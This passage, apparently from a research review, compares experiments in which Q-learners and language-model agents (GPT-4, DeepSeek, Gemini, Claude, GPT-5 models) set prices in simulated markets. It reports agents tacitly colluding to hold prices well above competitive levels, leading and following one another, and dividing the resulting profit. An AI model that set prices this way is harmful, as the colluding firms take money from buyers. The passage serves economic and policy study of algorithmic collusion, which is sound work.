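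This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Each of the three results comes from a single run of at most 300 rounds with the single-price agent. Bichler and colleagues did not test the distribution agent, which had the best-documented advantage, against any full-information algorithm. The logit market offers some support, since five runs of the single-price agent against full-information regret matching ended practically at the Nash price.

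### Which strategy would a firm choose?

High prices between two copies of one agent are less worrying if no sensible firm would choose that agent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines this choice in the logit market, where products are not identical. In its game, each firm chooses a pricing strategy rather than a price. A strategy combines a starting policy, usually learned in earlier play, with a way of adapting to a new opponent. The researchers simulate the strategies against one another and use the resulting profits to find pairs of strategies from which neither firm would want to switch. They analyse Q-learning, UCB and language models in separate games, with one exception.

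The paper sorts the Q-learning policies by how well each one colluded with its training partner and how well it performed against an opponent designed to exploit it. When the firms have equal costs, one equilibrium is for both to choose fast learning and policies that collude but can be exploited. This gives a profit index of about 0.70 after 10,000 rounds. Another equilibrium, in which firms choose at random among several collusive strategies, gives about 0.50. Collusion can therefore survive when firms choose their algorithms selfishly.

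When one firm's cost is 1 and the other's is 0.8, the lower-cost firm chooses the least collusive policies and high profits no longer last. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.76 with a larger cost gap, but both of their firms used the same algorithm with the same settings, whether or not those settings suited each firm.

UCB strategies earned higher profits against each other than Q-learning strategies did. Luo and colleagues studied the two types in separate games, except that they added one Q-learner with random starting values to the UCB game. Firms chose that Q-learner in equilibrium, although most trained Q-learners can easily exploit it. A firm that noticed its rival using UCB would therefore have good reason to use something else, which makes the high prices that result when both firms use UCB less of a practical concern.

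The researchers built the language-model agents on GPT-5 mini and varied their prompts and the past games they could read. Two of the six strategies compared formed equilibria, both with profits close to joint monopoly. One agent had read a history of play against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its opponent's last move, and its prompt suggested predicting and responding to the rival's strategy. The other had read a history of play against a collusive Q-learner that was hard to exploit, and had no strategic advice. An agent with neither history nor advice could exploit the one with the tit-for-tat history, but a firm would earn more by cooperating with that opponent, so exploiting it was not an equilibrium.

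The agent without history or advice is closest to the original design of Fish and colleagues, and it charged the competitive price unless the game began at a collusive one. This fits the low prices GPT-5 set in *EconEvals*. The collusive equilibria therefore depend on firms giving their agents a record of successful cooperation, a more deliberate step than telling a model to maximise profit. The games were also small, with 50 rounds and only four possible prices. A strategy outside the six might have broken either equilibrium.

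Figures from Bichler and colleagues allow a rough version of the same exercise for identical products. Two single-price agents earned about 111 each per round, and two distribution agents about 6.5 each. In the mixed market with visible prices, the distribution agent earned 168 and the single-price agent 87. On these numbers, a firm would earn more by using the type of agent its rival is not using. The comparison is loose because the mixed market was run only once, and its distribution agent, unlike those in self-play, updated every round and saw its rival's prices. If the pattern held, firms would tend to choose different types of agent, and buyers would pay close to the monopoly price.

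## How do patience, information about rivals and the number of firms change the outcome?

In theory, a firm keeps its price high only if it cares enough about future profit and expects its rivals to notice a price cut. The more rivals it has, the more patient it must be. Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with language-model agents in the standard logit market. Prices fell when an agent became less patient or could no longer see its rival's prices. The effect of adding firms is harder to judge, because they compare markets of every size with the Nash price for two firms.

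### What the theory predicts

The first proposition applies the grim-trigger threshold to any common target price by replacing the joint-monopoly profit with a firm's profit at that price, πᶜ. The target can be sustained only if both firms are patient enough to meet the threshold. Keppo and colleagues also prove, for linear demand, that a higher target requires more patience, because a firm gains more by undercutting a higher price. The threshold also rises with the target price in the logit duopoly. If firms can make the most profitable cut, it is about 0.10 for a common price of 1.60, 0.26 for 1.80 and 0.39 for the joint-monopoly price of 1.925.

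The second proposition deals with information. Suppose a firm's rival detects a cut only with probability ρ, and that an undetected cut has no later consequences. With πᴰ for the profit from a one-round cut and πᴺ for the Nash profit, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᶜ) / [πᴰ − πᶜ + ρ(πᶜ − πᴺ)].

At the joint-monopoly price, the patience threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.56 if the rival detects half of all price cuts, and to 0.87 if it detects one in ten. If the rival detects none, no firm is patient enough to hold that price. A firm's temptation to undercut therefore depends on what its rival can see, so when only one firm can see prices, that firm has more reason to undercut.

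However, even a small chance of being noticed is enough to deter a patient firm from cutting its price. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would hold the joint-monopoly price even if its rival noticed only one price cut in 25. The model therefore predicts that poor information will break up collusion between patient firms only when they can hardly detect cuts at all.

### Agents with a stated discount factor

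The agents in the main experiments run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each prompt includes the firm's cost, the number of sellers, a discount factor (0.95 for a "patient" agent and 0 for a "myopic" one), a history of up to 100 past rounds, and the strategy the agent wrote in the previous round. It does not include the demand formula. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run stopped early once all the firms' prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row.

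Tests before the main experiments checked whether the model could handle pricing problems. When the prompt included the demand formula, with unusual parameters that the model was unlikely to have memorised, one seller in a one-round duopoly came within 5 percent of the Nash price in 46 of 50 trials and the other in 42. A single owner of two products came within 5 percent of the best price for each in 48 of 50 trials. Without the formula, a lone seller began at 1.33 to 1.50, tried prices as high as 5.00, and settled by round 224 at 1.82, about 1 percent above the best price. This last test is the most relevant because agents in the main experiments also lack the formula, but it was run only once.

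The table gives the results for two firms. Agents are patient, and see each other's prices, unless the first column indicates otherwise.

| Firms in the market | Price | Above the Nash price | Price index | Average rounds before the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
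| Only one agent sees its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
| Agent and a Q-learner that no longer learns | 1.506 (lowest price) | 2% | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 (lowest price) | 8% | 0.24 | 1,000 |

The two myopic agents used the same model and had the same gaps in their knowledge as the patient agents, yet they ended almost exactly at the Nash price, with little variation across the ten runs. It is therefore unlikely that the patient agents charged 1.80 simply because they could not find the competitive price.

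The patient agents' prices might have fallen if the runs had continued. The stopping rule ends a run when the firms' prices are close together, whether or not those prices would last. Runs with patient pairs stopped after 195 rounds on average, while the o3-mini agents in Bagaria and colleagues' experiments needed 500 to 700 rounds to reach the Nash price. A decline that slow would not have appeared in these results.

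### One patient agent against one myopic agent

The myopic agent, with a discount factor of 0, has no reason to resist undercutting, so the model predicts the Nash price of 1.47. The actual average was 1.62, so the experiment supports the direction of the prediction but not its level.

One run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail suggests why. The patient agent charged about 1.65 and wrote that this avoided a price war, while the myopic agent charged about 1.60. The myopic agent was nearly maximising its current profit, because the most profitable single-round reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, and charging 1.60 instead reduces profit by only about 1 percent. At these prices the myopic agent would earn about 29.8 a round (with quantities scaled by 100, as before), compared with 26.4 for the patient agent. Prices stayed high because the patient agent accepted earning less than its rival,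 as the single-price agents of Bichler and colleagues did when a rival undercut them.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two patient agents charged 1.80 and two myopic agents charged 1.47, which averages to 1.64. A mixed pair charged 1.62. Replacing one patient agent with a myopic one thus removed a little over half of the markup, about what one would expect if each agent contributed its own tendency and the mismatch added almost nothing. These figures do not support the paper's broader conclusion that a difference in time horizons itself disrupts coordination.

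### A vague preference for earlier profit

Fish and colleagues tested patience differently and found no effect. In March and April 2025 they ran 12 duopolies with GPT-4 and a new prompt, P3. It changed the goal in P2 to maximising profit over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for P2, and the average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6.

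The two experiments gave the agents very different instructions, so their results do not necessarily conflict on whether language models respond to patience. One used a discount factor of 0, which makes future profit worthless, while the other stated a preference for earlier profit, which is compatible with any discount factor below 1, including the 0.95 of the patient agents. Under grim trigger, two firms could sustain a common price of 1.69 with a discount factor of only about 0.17. A rational firm that followed P3 might therefore have had no reason to change its price, so the lack of an effect does not show that GPT-4 ignores discounting.

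P3 did change what the agents wrote. Plans written under P3 were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as those written under P2, and 91 of the 94 sentences discussing them were about avoiding them. Fish and colleagues speculate that telling the model to care less about the future made it think about the future more, much as people who try to suppress a thought often dwell on it. If so, the extra attention to price wars could have cancelled out any tendency to discount.

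An agent's behaviour under a stated discount factor of 0 does not show that it discounts. Discounting means weighing a gain now against a loss later, but to follow this instruction the agent only has to maximise its profit in the current round. The Gemini agents of Yao, Chen and Zhang likewise reached the Nash equilibrium when their prompt simply told them to maximise profit for the current round. Keppo and colleagues describe prices as rising steadily with the stated discount factor, but they report results for only two values, 0 and 0.95.

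Intermediate discount factors would better test whether an agent weighs future profit correctly. In the logit duopoly, firms with a discount factor of 0.5 can sustain the joint-monopoly price, but firms with 0.3 cannot. An agent that weighed future profit correctly could therefore behave similarly at 0.5 and 0.95 but would have to accept a lower price at 0.3. An agent that treated the number as a general cue to be more or less cooperative might change its price gradually across the whole range.

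Experiments with other games have used more than two values, and their results conflict:

- *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a game in which players decide whether to help one another at a cost to themselves. As the stated discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, most models cooperated more, especially reasoning models.
- *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. Gemini cooperated less as the future became less likely, and stopped altogether when the chance of ending reached 75 percent. OpenAI's models cooperated more, and at 75 percent they cooperated unconditionally, although they then had the least to gain from it.
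- *CoopEval* (2026) found that mechanisms based on players' reputations tended to work better when further rounds were less likely, which is also the reverse of what theory predicts.

Whether an agent discounts therefore appears to depend on the model and the task. None of these games involves setting prices, so they don't establish how pricing agents would respond. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an agent with a stated discount factor of 0.5 will behave as a firm with that discount factor should.

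### When only one agent can see its rival's prices

Firms often have unequal information. Keppo and colleagues give the example of NielsenIQ, a market-research company that sells detailed competitor prices to premium clients and only category averages to others. In their experiment, both agents were patient, but only one could see its rival's past prices. The other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

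In the run the paper describes, the agent without rival prices chose 1.60 early and kept it, writing that it preferred caution without concrete data. The informed agent tried 1.65, found that its rival did not follow, and settled at 1.55. The most profitable one-round reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, so the informed agent was again close to maximising its current profit. At these prices, it would have earned about 27.7 a round and its rival 24.8. The average price varied little between runs, so most of them probably ended similarly.

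The informed agent undercut its rival, as the second proposition predicts, but there is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve detection. The uninformed agent held a fixed price above the Nash level, and the informed agent learned how to respond to it. On this account, the final price depends mainly on where the uninformed agent happens to stop. If it had stopped at 1.80, the best reply would have been 1.61.

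The uninformed agent also had more information about its rival than the model assumes. Demand in this market has no random element, so if a firm keeps its own price fixed, any change in its sales must come from its rival. If both firms charged 1.80 and one cut to 1.61, the other's share of buyers would fall from 41 to 28 percent. An agent that studied its own sales could have detected every cut of that size, and the model predicts no loss of collusion when all such cuts are detected. The experiment changed what the agent could read directly, and the agent apparently did not infer the missing information from its sales.

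Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked rival prices, so the drop from 1.80 to 1.58 could come from the agents having unequal information or from the market having less information overall. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rival prices from both agents in the logit market lowered the price index from 0.97 to 0.56, so a lack of information alone can have a large effect.

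### The same tests with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests of patience and data access with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, in five runs per condition. They conclude that the pattern is the same, since prices were again highest with two patient agents and lowest with two myopic ones, but the price levels were very different. The last column below shows the estimated profit for each firm if both charged the average price. Each firm would earn 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.8 at the joint-monopoly price.

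| Firms in the market | Average price | Above or below the Nash price | Estimated profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.312 | +57% | 23.9 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.999 | +36% | 33.3 |
| Only one agent sees its rival's prices | 2.087 | +42% | 31.8 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.046 | −29% | 2.3 |

The myopic agents, which had a discount factor of 0, priced barely above their cost of 1. A short-sighted firm maximising its current profit would have charged more. If its rival charged 1.046, it could more than triple its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33. The model may have applied the textbook result for identical products, where price equals cost, to a market where the products differ.

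The patient agents priced so far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.925 that they would earn little more than at the Nash price. Making one agent myopic, or hiding prices from one of them, brought the average price down towards the joint-monopoly level but would have raised the firms' combined profit by a third or more. Differences between firms lowered prices with both models, but with GPT-5-mini they brought prices closer to the level that maximises the firms' joint profit.

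### Rivals with a smaller model or an older algorithm

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the price, although the two agents took more than twice as long to agree on one. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger model led and the smaller one followed, and that such roles can stabilise collusion. In the run they describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. But the larger model ended at about 1.75, just below its rival's 1.80. At those prices it would earn 34.3 a round and its rival 30.0, so it looks at least as much like an undercutter as a leader. The study has no market with two small models, so it is unclear whether the difference in size helped or merely did little harm.

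Keppo and colleagues also trained pairs of Q-learners against each other, then matched a trained Q-learner with a patient language-model agent. In one version the Q-learner had stopped learning, and in the other it kept learning and experimenting. The two agents' prices never stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of algorithm cannot coordinate, because a Q-learner does not treat a high price as an offer to cooperate.

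The evidence for that conclusion is limited. For runs that never met the stopping rule, the paper reports the lowest price in round 1,000 rather than the average. Even that lowest price was 8 percent above the Nash level when the Q-learner kept learning, so that market was not fully competitive. A Q-learner that tries random prices will also tend to break any run of 100 similar prices, even if both firms usually charge high prices.

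The comparison also lacks a control for unfamiliar opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners matched with partners from other training runs had a price index of only 0.13, although both sides used the same kind of algorithm. A Q-learner's price index may be just as low with any partner it has not trained with. If so, requiring firms to use different kinds of algorithm would matter less than Keppo and colleagues suggest.

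### Adding more firms

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level, respectively, and classify collusion as high, medium and low. But all three percentages are measured against 1.47, the Nash price for two firms. They give this competitive benchmark in a note to their results and do not adjust it when they discuss the number of sellers.

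The Nash price falls as firms enter, so in larger markets a fixed benchmark understates how far prices are above the competitive level. Garra corrected for this in a related experiment, where adding a third seller that priced at random lowered the benchmark from 1.473 to 1.389. The next table compares each market with its own Nash and joint-monopoly prices. The profit index assumes that every firm charges the price in the second column.

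| Firms | Price | Own Nash price | Markup in the paper | Markup over own Nash price | Price index | Profit index | Average rounds before the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.91 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.514 (lowest price) | 1.312 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1,000 |

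The correction changes the result for five firms most, raising their markup over the benchmark from 3 percent, which looks almost competitive, to 15 percent. Even 15 percent is too low, because it is based on 1.514, the lowest of the five prices, rather than on their average. If all five firms charged 1.514, each would earn about 60 percent more than at the Nash equilibrium. Four firms have a larger markup over their own Nash price than two firms do, although they are further from the joint-monopoly price. Prices still fall from three firms to five, but they stay above the competitive level.

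The three-firm price equals the joint-monopoly price, which is exactly 2.00 with these parameters. The agents could not have calculated that price without the demand formula, and one explained its choice of 2.00 by pointing out that its competitors were charging the same. They may have settled on 2.00 because it is a round number rather than because it maximizes joint profit. All the runs used the same demand and cost parameters, so it is hard to tell whether three firms would keep prices higher than two in other markets.

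Prices took longer to converge in larger groups, and the five-firm markets never met the stopping rule. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, four agents settled on prices between 1.55 and 1.65, while the explanations from five agents repeatedly raised the risk of undercutting. Some of the delay comes from the rule itself, because it requires every pair of prices to be close together. Two firms form one pair, four form six and five form ten. One agent that keeps changing its price can prevent a five-firm market from meeting the rule even when the other four agree.

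Lack of patience cannot explain the lower prices, since a discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain the joint-monopoly price in all of these markets. The firms probably have trouble finding a common price because they cannot talk. Theory gives no fixed number of firms that makes this impossible, and other models found a common price in larger markets. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared two- and three-firm markets across nine models. All three proprietary models stayed above the Nash level with three firms, though by less than with two. In Lee's markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the average profit index was 0.79. In Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity experiments, five GPT-4 agents kept prices 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level.

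### What agents can work out for themselves

Nearly all of these agents lack the demand formula, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. When GPT-4 or the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was the only seller, it found the best price from its own sales and profits, although GPT-4 did so reliably only when it could reread its notes. Two myopic DeepSeek agents also reached the Nash price without the formula.

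Information about rivals has a larger effect on the outcome, even when an agent could in principle infer it or do without it. Two examples are the uninformed agent in the logit duopoly and, in the larger quantity games of Yao, Chen and Zhang, the Gemini agents that became erratic when they saw only total output.

Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably restore competition. It lowered prices in the logit market, but in Bichler and colleagues' mixed market with identical products, prices stayed far above cost even when one firm could not see the other's.

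## What happens when rival firms run different models?

Rival firms that run different models keep prices high with some combinations of models and compete prices down with others. This matters for real markets, where sellers may buy pricing tools from vendors that build on different models. Most experiments so far gave every firm the same model.

In theory, mixing models could either lower prices or raise them. Firms that cannot talk have to arrive at a common price and guess how their rivals will react to a cut. Both tasks should be easier when the rivals are copies of the same model, so mixing models should lower prices. Consistent with this, Q-learners' prices fell close to the Nash level when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with unfamiliar partners. But if one model tends to hold a high price and another tends to follow, the first could raise prices across the market.

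Earlier experiments with two firms found little effect from mixing models. Keppo and colleagues saw almost no change in price when they paired a large and a small version of one model. In the quantity game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different providers scored about as high on a collusion scale as same-model pairs. In October 2026, Lee published a much larger test with four firms.

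### Four models in eleven markets

Lee used the cheapest model available from each of four providers in September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model listed as deepseek-flash. Lee calls them Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, but the results apply only to these versions and settings.

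One model's behavior is a poor guide to how other models from the same provider will behave. In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o set prices well above the Nash level, while GPT-5 set them almost at it. The same study asked models to balance a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. On a scale where 1 means prioritizing only revenue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69.

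Lee's firms compete in the standard logit market, where the Nash price for four firms is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. In four of the eleven markets, all the firms run the same model. In six, two firms run one model and two run another. In the last, each firm runs a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds.

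A run counts as settled if a price changed in at most five of those 50 rounds. In a 300-round pilot with the single-model markets, results from rounds 151 to 200 nearly matched those from rounds 251 to 300. But the pilot can't rule out a slower decline like the one Bagaria and colleagues saw with o3-mini.

### What each model does against copies of itself

The four models produced very different markets.

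| Model in all four firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs with a profit index of at least 0.6 | Runs priced above 2.35 | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 | 14 | 0 |

Claude firms all opened at 2.50, lowered their prices together, and settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds. In half of the DeepSeek runs, the firms undercut each other a cent at a time until prices were near the Nash level. In the other half, prices stopped falling somewhere between 1.60 and 2.20. The DeepSeek agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion, so their use of the term is weak evidence of what they were doing.

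Lee finds large differences between models, most of which survive correction for multiple tests, and concludes that the tendency to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model. "Fixed" is too strong because Lee tested only one prompt, and Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices substantially with a few sentences in the prompt.

### Prices above the monopoly level

GPT's firms earned little, with a profit index of −0.15, because their high prices drove most buyers out of the market, not because they competed fiercely. They charged 2.62 on average, well above the joint-monopoly price. Prices drifted up to between 2.80 and 3.20 in 14 of the 20 runs and fell below cost in two others.

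The cause seems to be the rule the GPT agents followed. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only an intention to stay close to their rivals and adjust if the gap grew too wide. When all four firms follow such a rule, nothing ties the price to a particular level, and the market follows whichever firm moved last.

Some Gemini markets failed differently, by staying at too high a price. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00, and Lee reports that four of the 20 all-Gemini runs never moved from that price. At 3.00, 93 percent of buyers buy nothing, compared with 24 percent at the joint-monopoly price. Each firm earns about 3.4 a round (with quantities scaled by 100), less than half the 8.15 it would earn at the Nash price.

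Lee also states that 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned substantially more than the Nash profit, which is impossible at a steady price of 3.00. So of the four runs, probably only two stayed at exactly 3.00, and the other two settled somewhat lower, though still above 2.35.

The frozen agents called their situation a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But any of them could have raised its profit for the round by about 40 percent by cutting its price ten cents, or about sixteenfold by cutting it to 1.79. They couldn't see this in their records because all four firms had posted the same price from the start, so every row in the table of the last 20 rounds was the same. Lee's shortened prompt also omits Fish and colleagues' advice to explore different pricing strategies.

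High prices of this kind are a different failure from collusion, which takes money from buyers but makes the colluding firms richer. In the all-GPT markets, buyers and firms together received less than half of the total gains they would have had under a joint monopoly. Buyers also did worse than under a joint monopoly in the all-Gemini markets. Lee attributes this to the frozen runs, but the average price of 2.29 implies that the other sixteen runs averaged at least 2.11, which is also slightly above the joint-monopoly price.

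### What mixing does to profits and prices

Mixing models had no significant effect on profit overall. The profit index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones (p = 0.38). Individual combinations varied much more. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it.

| Firms | Profit index | Single-model average | Price | Single-model average | Runs that settled |
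|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

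Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone, and came closer to the joint-monopoly profit than any other combination. With all four models in the market, average profit was almost exactly the Nash level. According to Lee, this is because Gemini raises profits when it has enough influence over where the market settles.

The statistical support for these effects is limited. Lee's main test randomly reshuffles runs between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts. Three effects have p-values below 0.05 (all four models, Gemini with Claude, and Gemini with DeepSeek), but none survives correction for the seven comparisons. On a second test, which compares the ranks of the runs, the drop with all four models survives (corrected p = 0.049). The gain for Gemini and Claude must also survive, although Lee does not mention it. Its uncorrected p-value is smaller (0.003 against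 0.007), and under the correction Lee uses, an effect survives whenever one with a larger p-value does.

The Gemini and GPT result is the least reliable, and Lee declines to interpret it. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and the profit index for this combination was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second.

Lee tests the effect of mixing on profit but not on price. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was below the average for the same models on their own. The profit index does not show this because the all-GPT firms earned little because they charged too much, whereas most of the unprofitable mixed markets had prices close to or below the Nash level.

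Buyers therefore did better in the mixed markets. Their surplus averaged 0.55 there and 0.17 in the single-model markets, on a scale where 0 is their surplus under joint monopoly and 1 is their surplus at the Nash price. Much of that gain came from disrupting the upward drift in GPT's prices. In the three pairs without GPT, mixing lowered the price by only 0.02 to 0.15, and nobody has tested whether those differences are due to chance.

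Mixing Gemini and Claude in one market raised profits without making buyers pay more on average. The mixed market's price of 2.08 was almost equal to the average of the two single-model prices, 2.29 for Gemini and 1.91 for Claude. Profits rose because 2.08 is close to the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit, while Gemini alone tended to price above that level and Claude alone below it.

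Adding a second model can therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on which model it replaces. Switching two firms in an all-DeepSeek market to Gemini raises the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, while switching two firms in an all-Gemini market to DeepSeek lowers it from 2.29 to 1.82.

### Why the starting price matters

Lee traces Gemini's influence to the first 30 rounds. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, in 220 cases each. DeepSeek's opening prices averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87, and both varied widely. Prices in markets with Gemini or Claude therefore usually fell at first. During this decline, Gemini changed its price in half of the rounds and DeepSeek in about three-quarters.

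After round 30, Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of rounds and Claude in only 3 percent, and in more than a third of cases a firm never changed its price again. The market therefore tended to stay at the price it had reached by then. When two Gemini firms competed, prices started high and were still high when the firms stopped changing them. When Claude faced DeepSeek, DeepSeek's frequent cuts brought the price down further before Claude stopped responding.

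This account fits most of the results, but the opening prices may come from the prompt, which gave a unit cost of 1 and a price range of 0 to 5. Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the maximum, and Claude's 2.50 is halfway between the minimum and the maximum. If the models calculated their first prices this way, a maximum of 3 instead of 5 would lower both opening prices and might change which model raises the market price. Lee did not vary the range or start the models at random prices, so the experiment cannot separate a model's general disposition from its reaction to the numbers in this prompt.

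GPT mainly made markets less stable. Of the 100 runs that included GPT, 11 settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Two GPT firms were enough to stop most markets from settling, even when the other two firms ran Gemini. Markets with only Gemini firms settled in 19 of 20 runs.

Lee calls this instability contagious and argues that the other models respond to GPT's small price movements as signals. The count of settled runs does not establish this, because a price change by any one firm counts as a change for the whole market. After round 30, a GPT firm changed its price in 23 percent of rounds. Two such firms moving independently would produce a change in about 20 of the last 50 rounds even if their rivals never moved. The markets that combined Gemini and GPT averaged 16.

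### Who earns the profit

In markets with two models, one usually earned more, and it was consistently the same one. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the table, a gap of 1 would equal the difference between joint-monopoly and Nash profits.

| Higher earner and its rival | Average prices | Gap in profit index | Runs in which the higher earner was ahead / level / behind |
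|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Claude | 1.53 and 1.59 | 0.12 | 10 / 7 / 3 |
| Claude and Gemini | 2.07 and 2.09 | 0.07 | 6 / 14 / 0 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini | 1.79 and 1.85 | 0.28 | 14 / 5 / 1 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.05 and 2.07 | 0.35 | 15 / 1 / 4 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.50 and 1.60 | 0.57 | 18 / 1 / 1 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.47 and 1.63 | 0.74 | 14 / 1 / 5 |

In every pair, the model with the lower average price earned more. When Gemini charges 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, each DeepSeek firm sells about 27 percent more than each Gemini firm and earns 19.7 a round, compared with 16.7 for Gemini. The Gemini firms still earn far more than they would at the Nash price, but they lose sales by charging more, and DeepSeek gets most of the benefit.

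GPT's losses have a different cause. Its average price was almost the same as Gemini's, but it earned much less because its price drifted, and tended to be above its rival's just after the rival had cut and below it just after the rival had raised. With all four models in the market, GPT had the lowest average price and still earned the least. Claude earned the most, at 0.16, followed by DeepSeek at 0.12 and Gemini at 0.09. This order differs from the one in the pairs, although Lee describes them as the same.

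*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out the standard model of price leadership, in which firms that hold up the price earn less than their rivals. The model divides an industry of identical firms into a cartel and a group of outsiders. The cartel chooses the price that maximises its members' joint profit. The outsiders take that price as given and produce until the cost of making one more unit equals the price. The cartel has to restrict its output to keep the price up, while the outsiders sell as much as they like at the same price. An outsider could copy a cartel member's output and earn the same profit, so when it chooses to produce more, it must be earning more.

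In one of their examples, four firms each pay q²/2 to make q units, and buyers want 4(1 − p) units at price p. Without a cartel, the price is 0.50 and each firm earns 0.125. If three firms form a cartel, the price rises to 0.58, each member earns 0.145, and the outsider earns 0.169.

The members accept this because any one of them would earn slightly less by leaving. The remaining cartel of two would set a price of only 0.53, and the firm that left would earn 0.142. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable cartel of this kind always exists when the number of firms is finite. A firm may therefore rationally keep leading even though it earns less than its followers.

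Lee argues that the language models reproduce this pattern without anyone telling them who should lead, but the resemblance is loose. In the theory, all firms charge the same price and the outsiders gain by producing more, whereas the followers in Lee's market gain by charging less. The theory also explains why a leader stays in the role, but Lee's results do not show that Gemini would lose by giving it up. At the prices above, a single Gemini firm that matched DeepSeek's price of 1.79 would have raised its profit for the round by about 12 percent.

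Other experiments have produced similar divisions of profit. In the mixed markets of Fish and colleagues, the GPT-4 firm whose prompt led to higher prices earned less than its rival. Bichler and colleagues saw one agent hold a price near the ceiling while another undercut it. These roles can also arise among copies of the same model. When Bichler and colleagues put three copies of their single-price agent in a market with identical products, the firms repeatedly undercut each other and then restored a high price, and they divided the profit 42, 34 and 23 percent. With four copies, all the firms held the ceiling price from round 74 and shared the profit equally. Each of those markets ran only once. Lee's 20 runs per pair are better evidence that a particular model can consistently take one role, at least with one prompt and one range of prices.

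The division of profit makes it harder for an authority to assign blame. Gemini led prices up but gained the least of the three models that profited from high prices. DeepSeek gained the most, although it had mostly been cutting its price.

### How settled agents respond to an undercut

Gemini and Claude did not respond to most late price cuts by rivals. Lee counted each time a rival newly undercut a firm by at least a cent, and checked whether the firm lowered its price in the next round.

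| Model | Cut its price in response, rounds 2–30 | Cut its price in response, rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |

The late responses were also weak. After round 30, when a Gemini firm's price was ten cents above its cheapest rival's, it cut its price by only about half a cent in the next round. A Claude firm with the same gap cut its price by a fifth of a cent. Such weak responses let DeepSeek stay six cents below Gemini and keep the extra profit.

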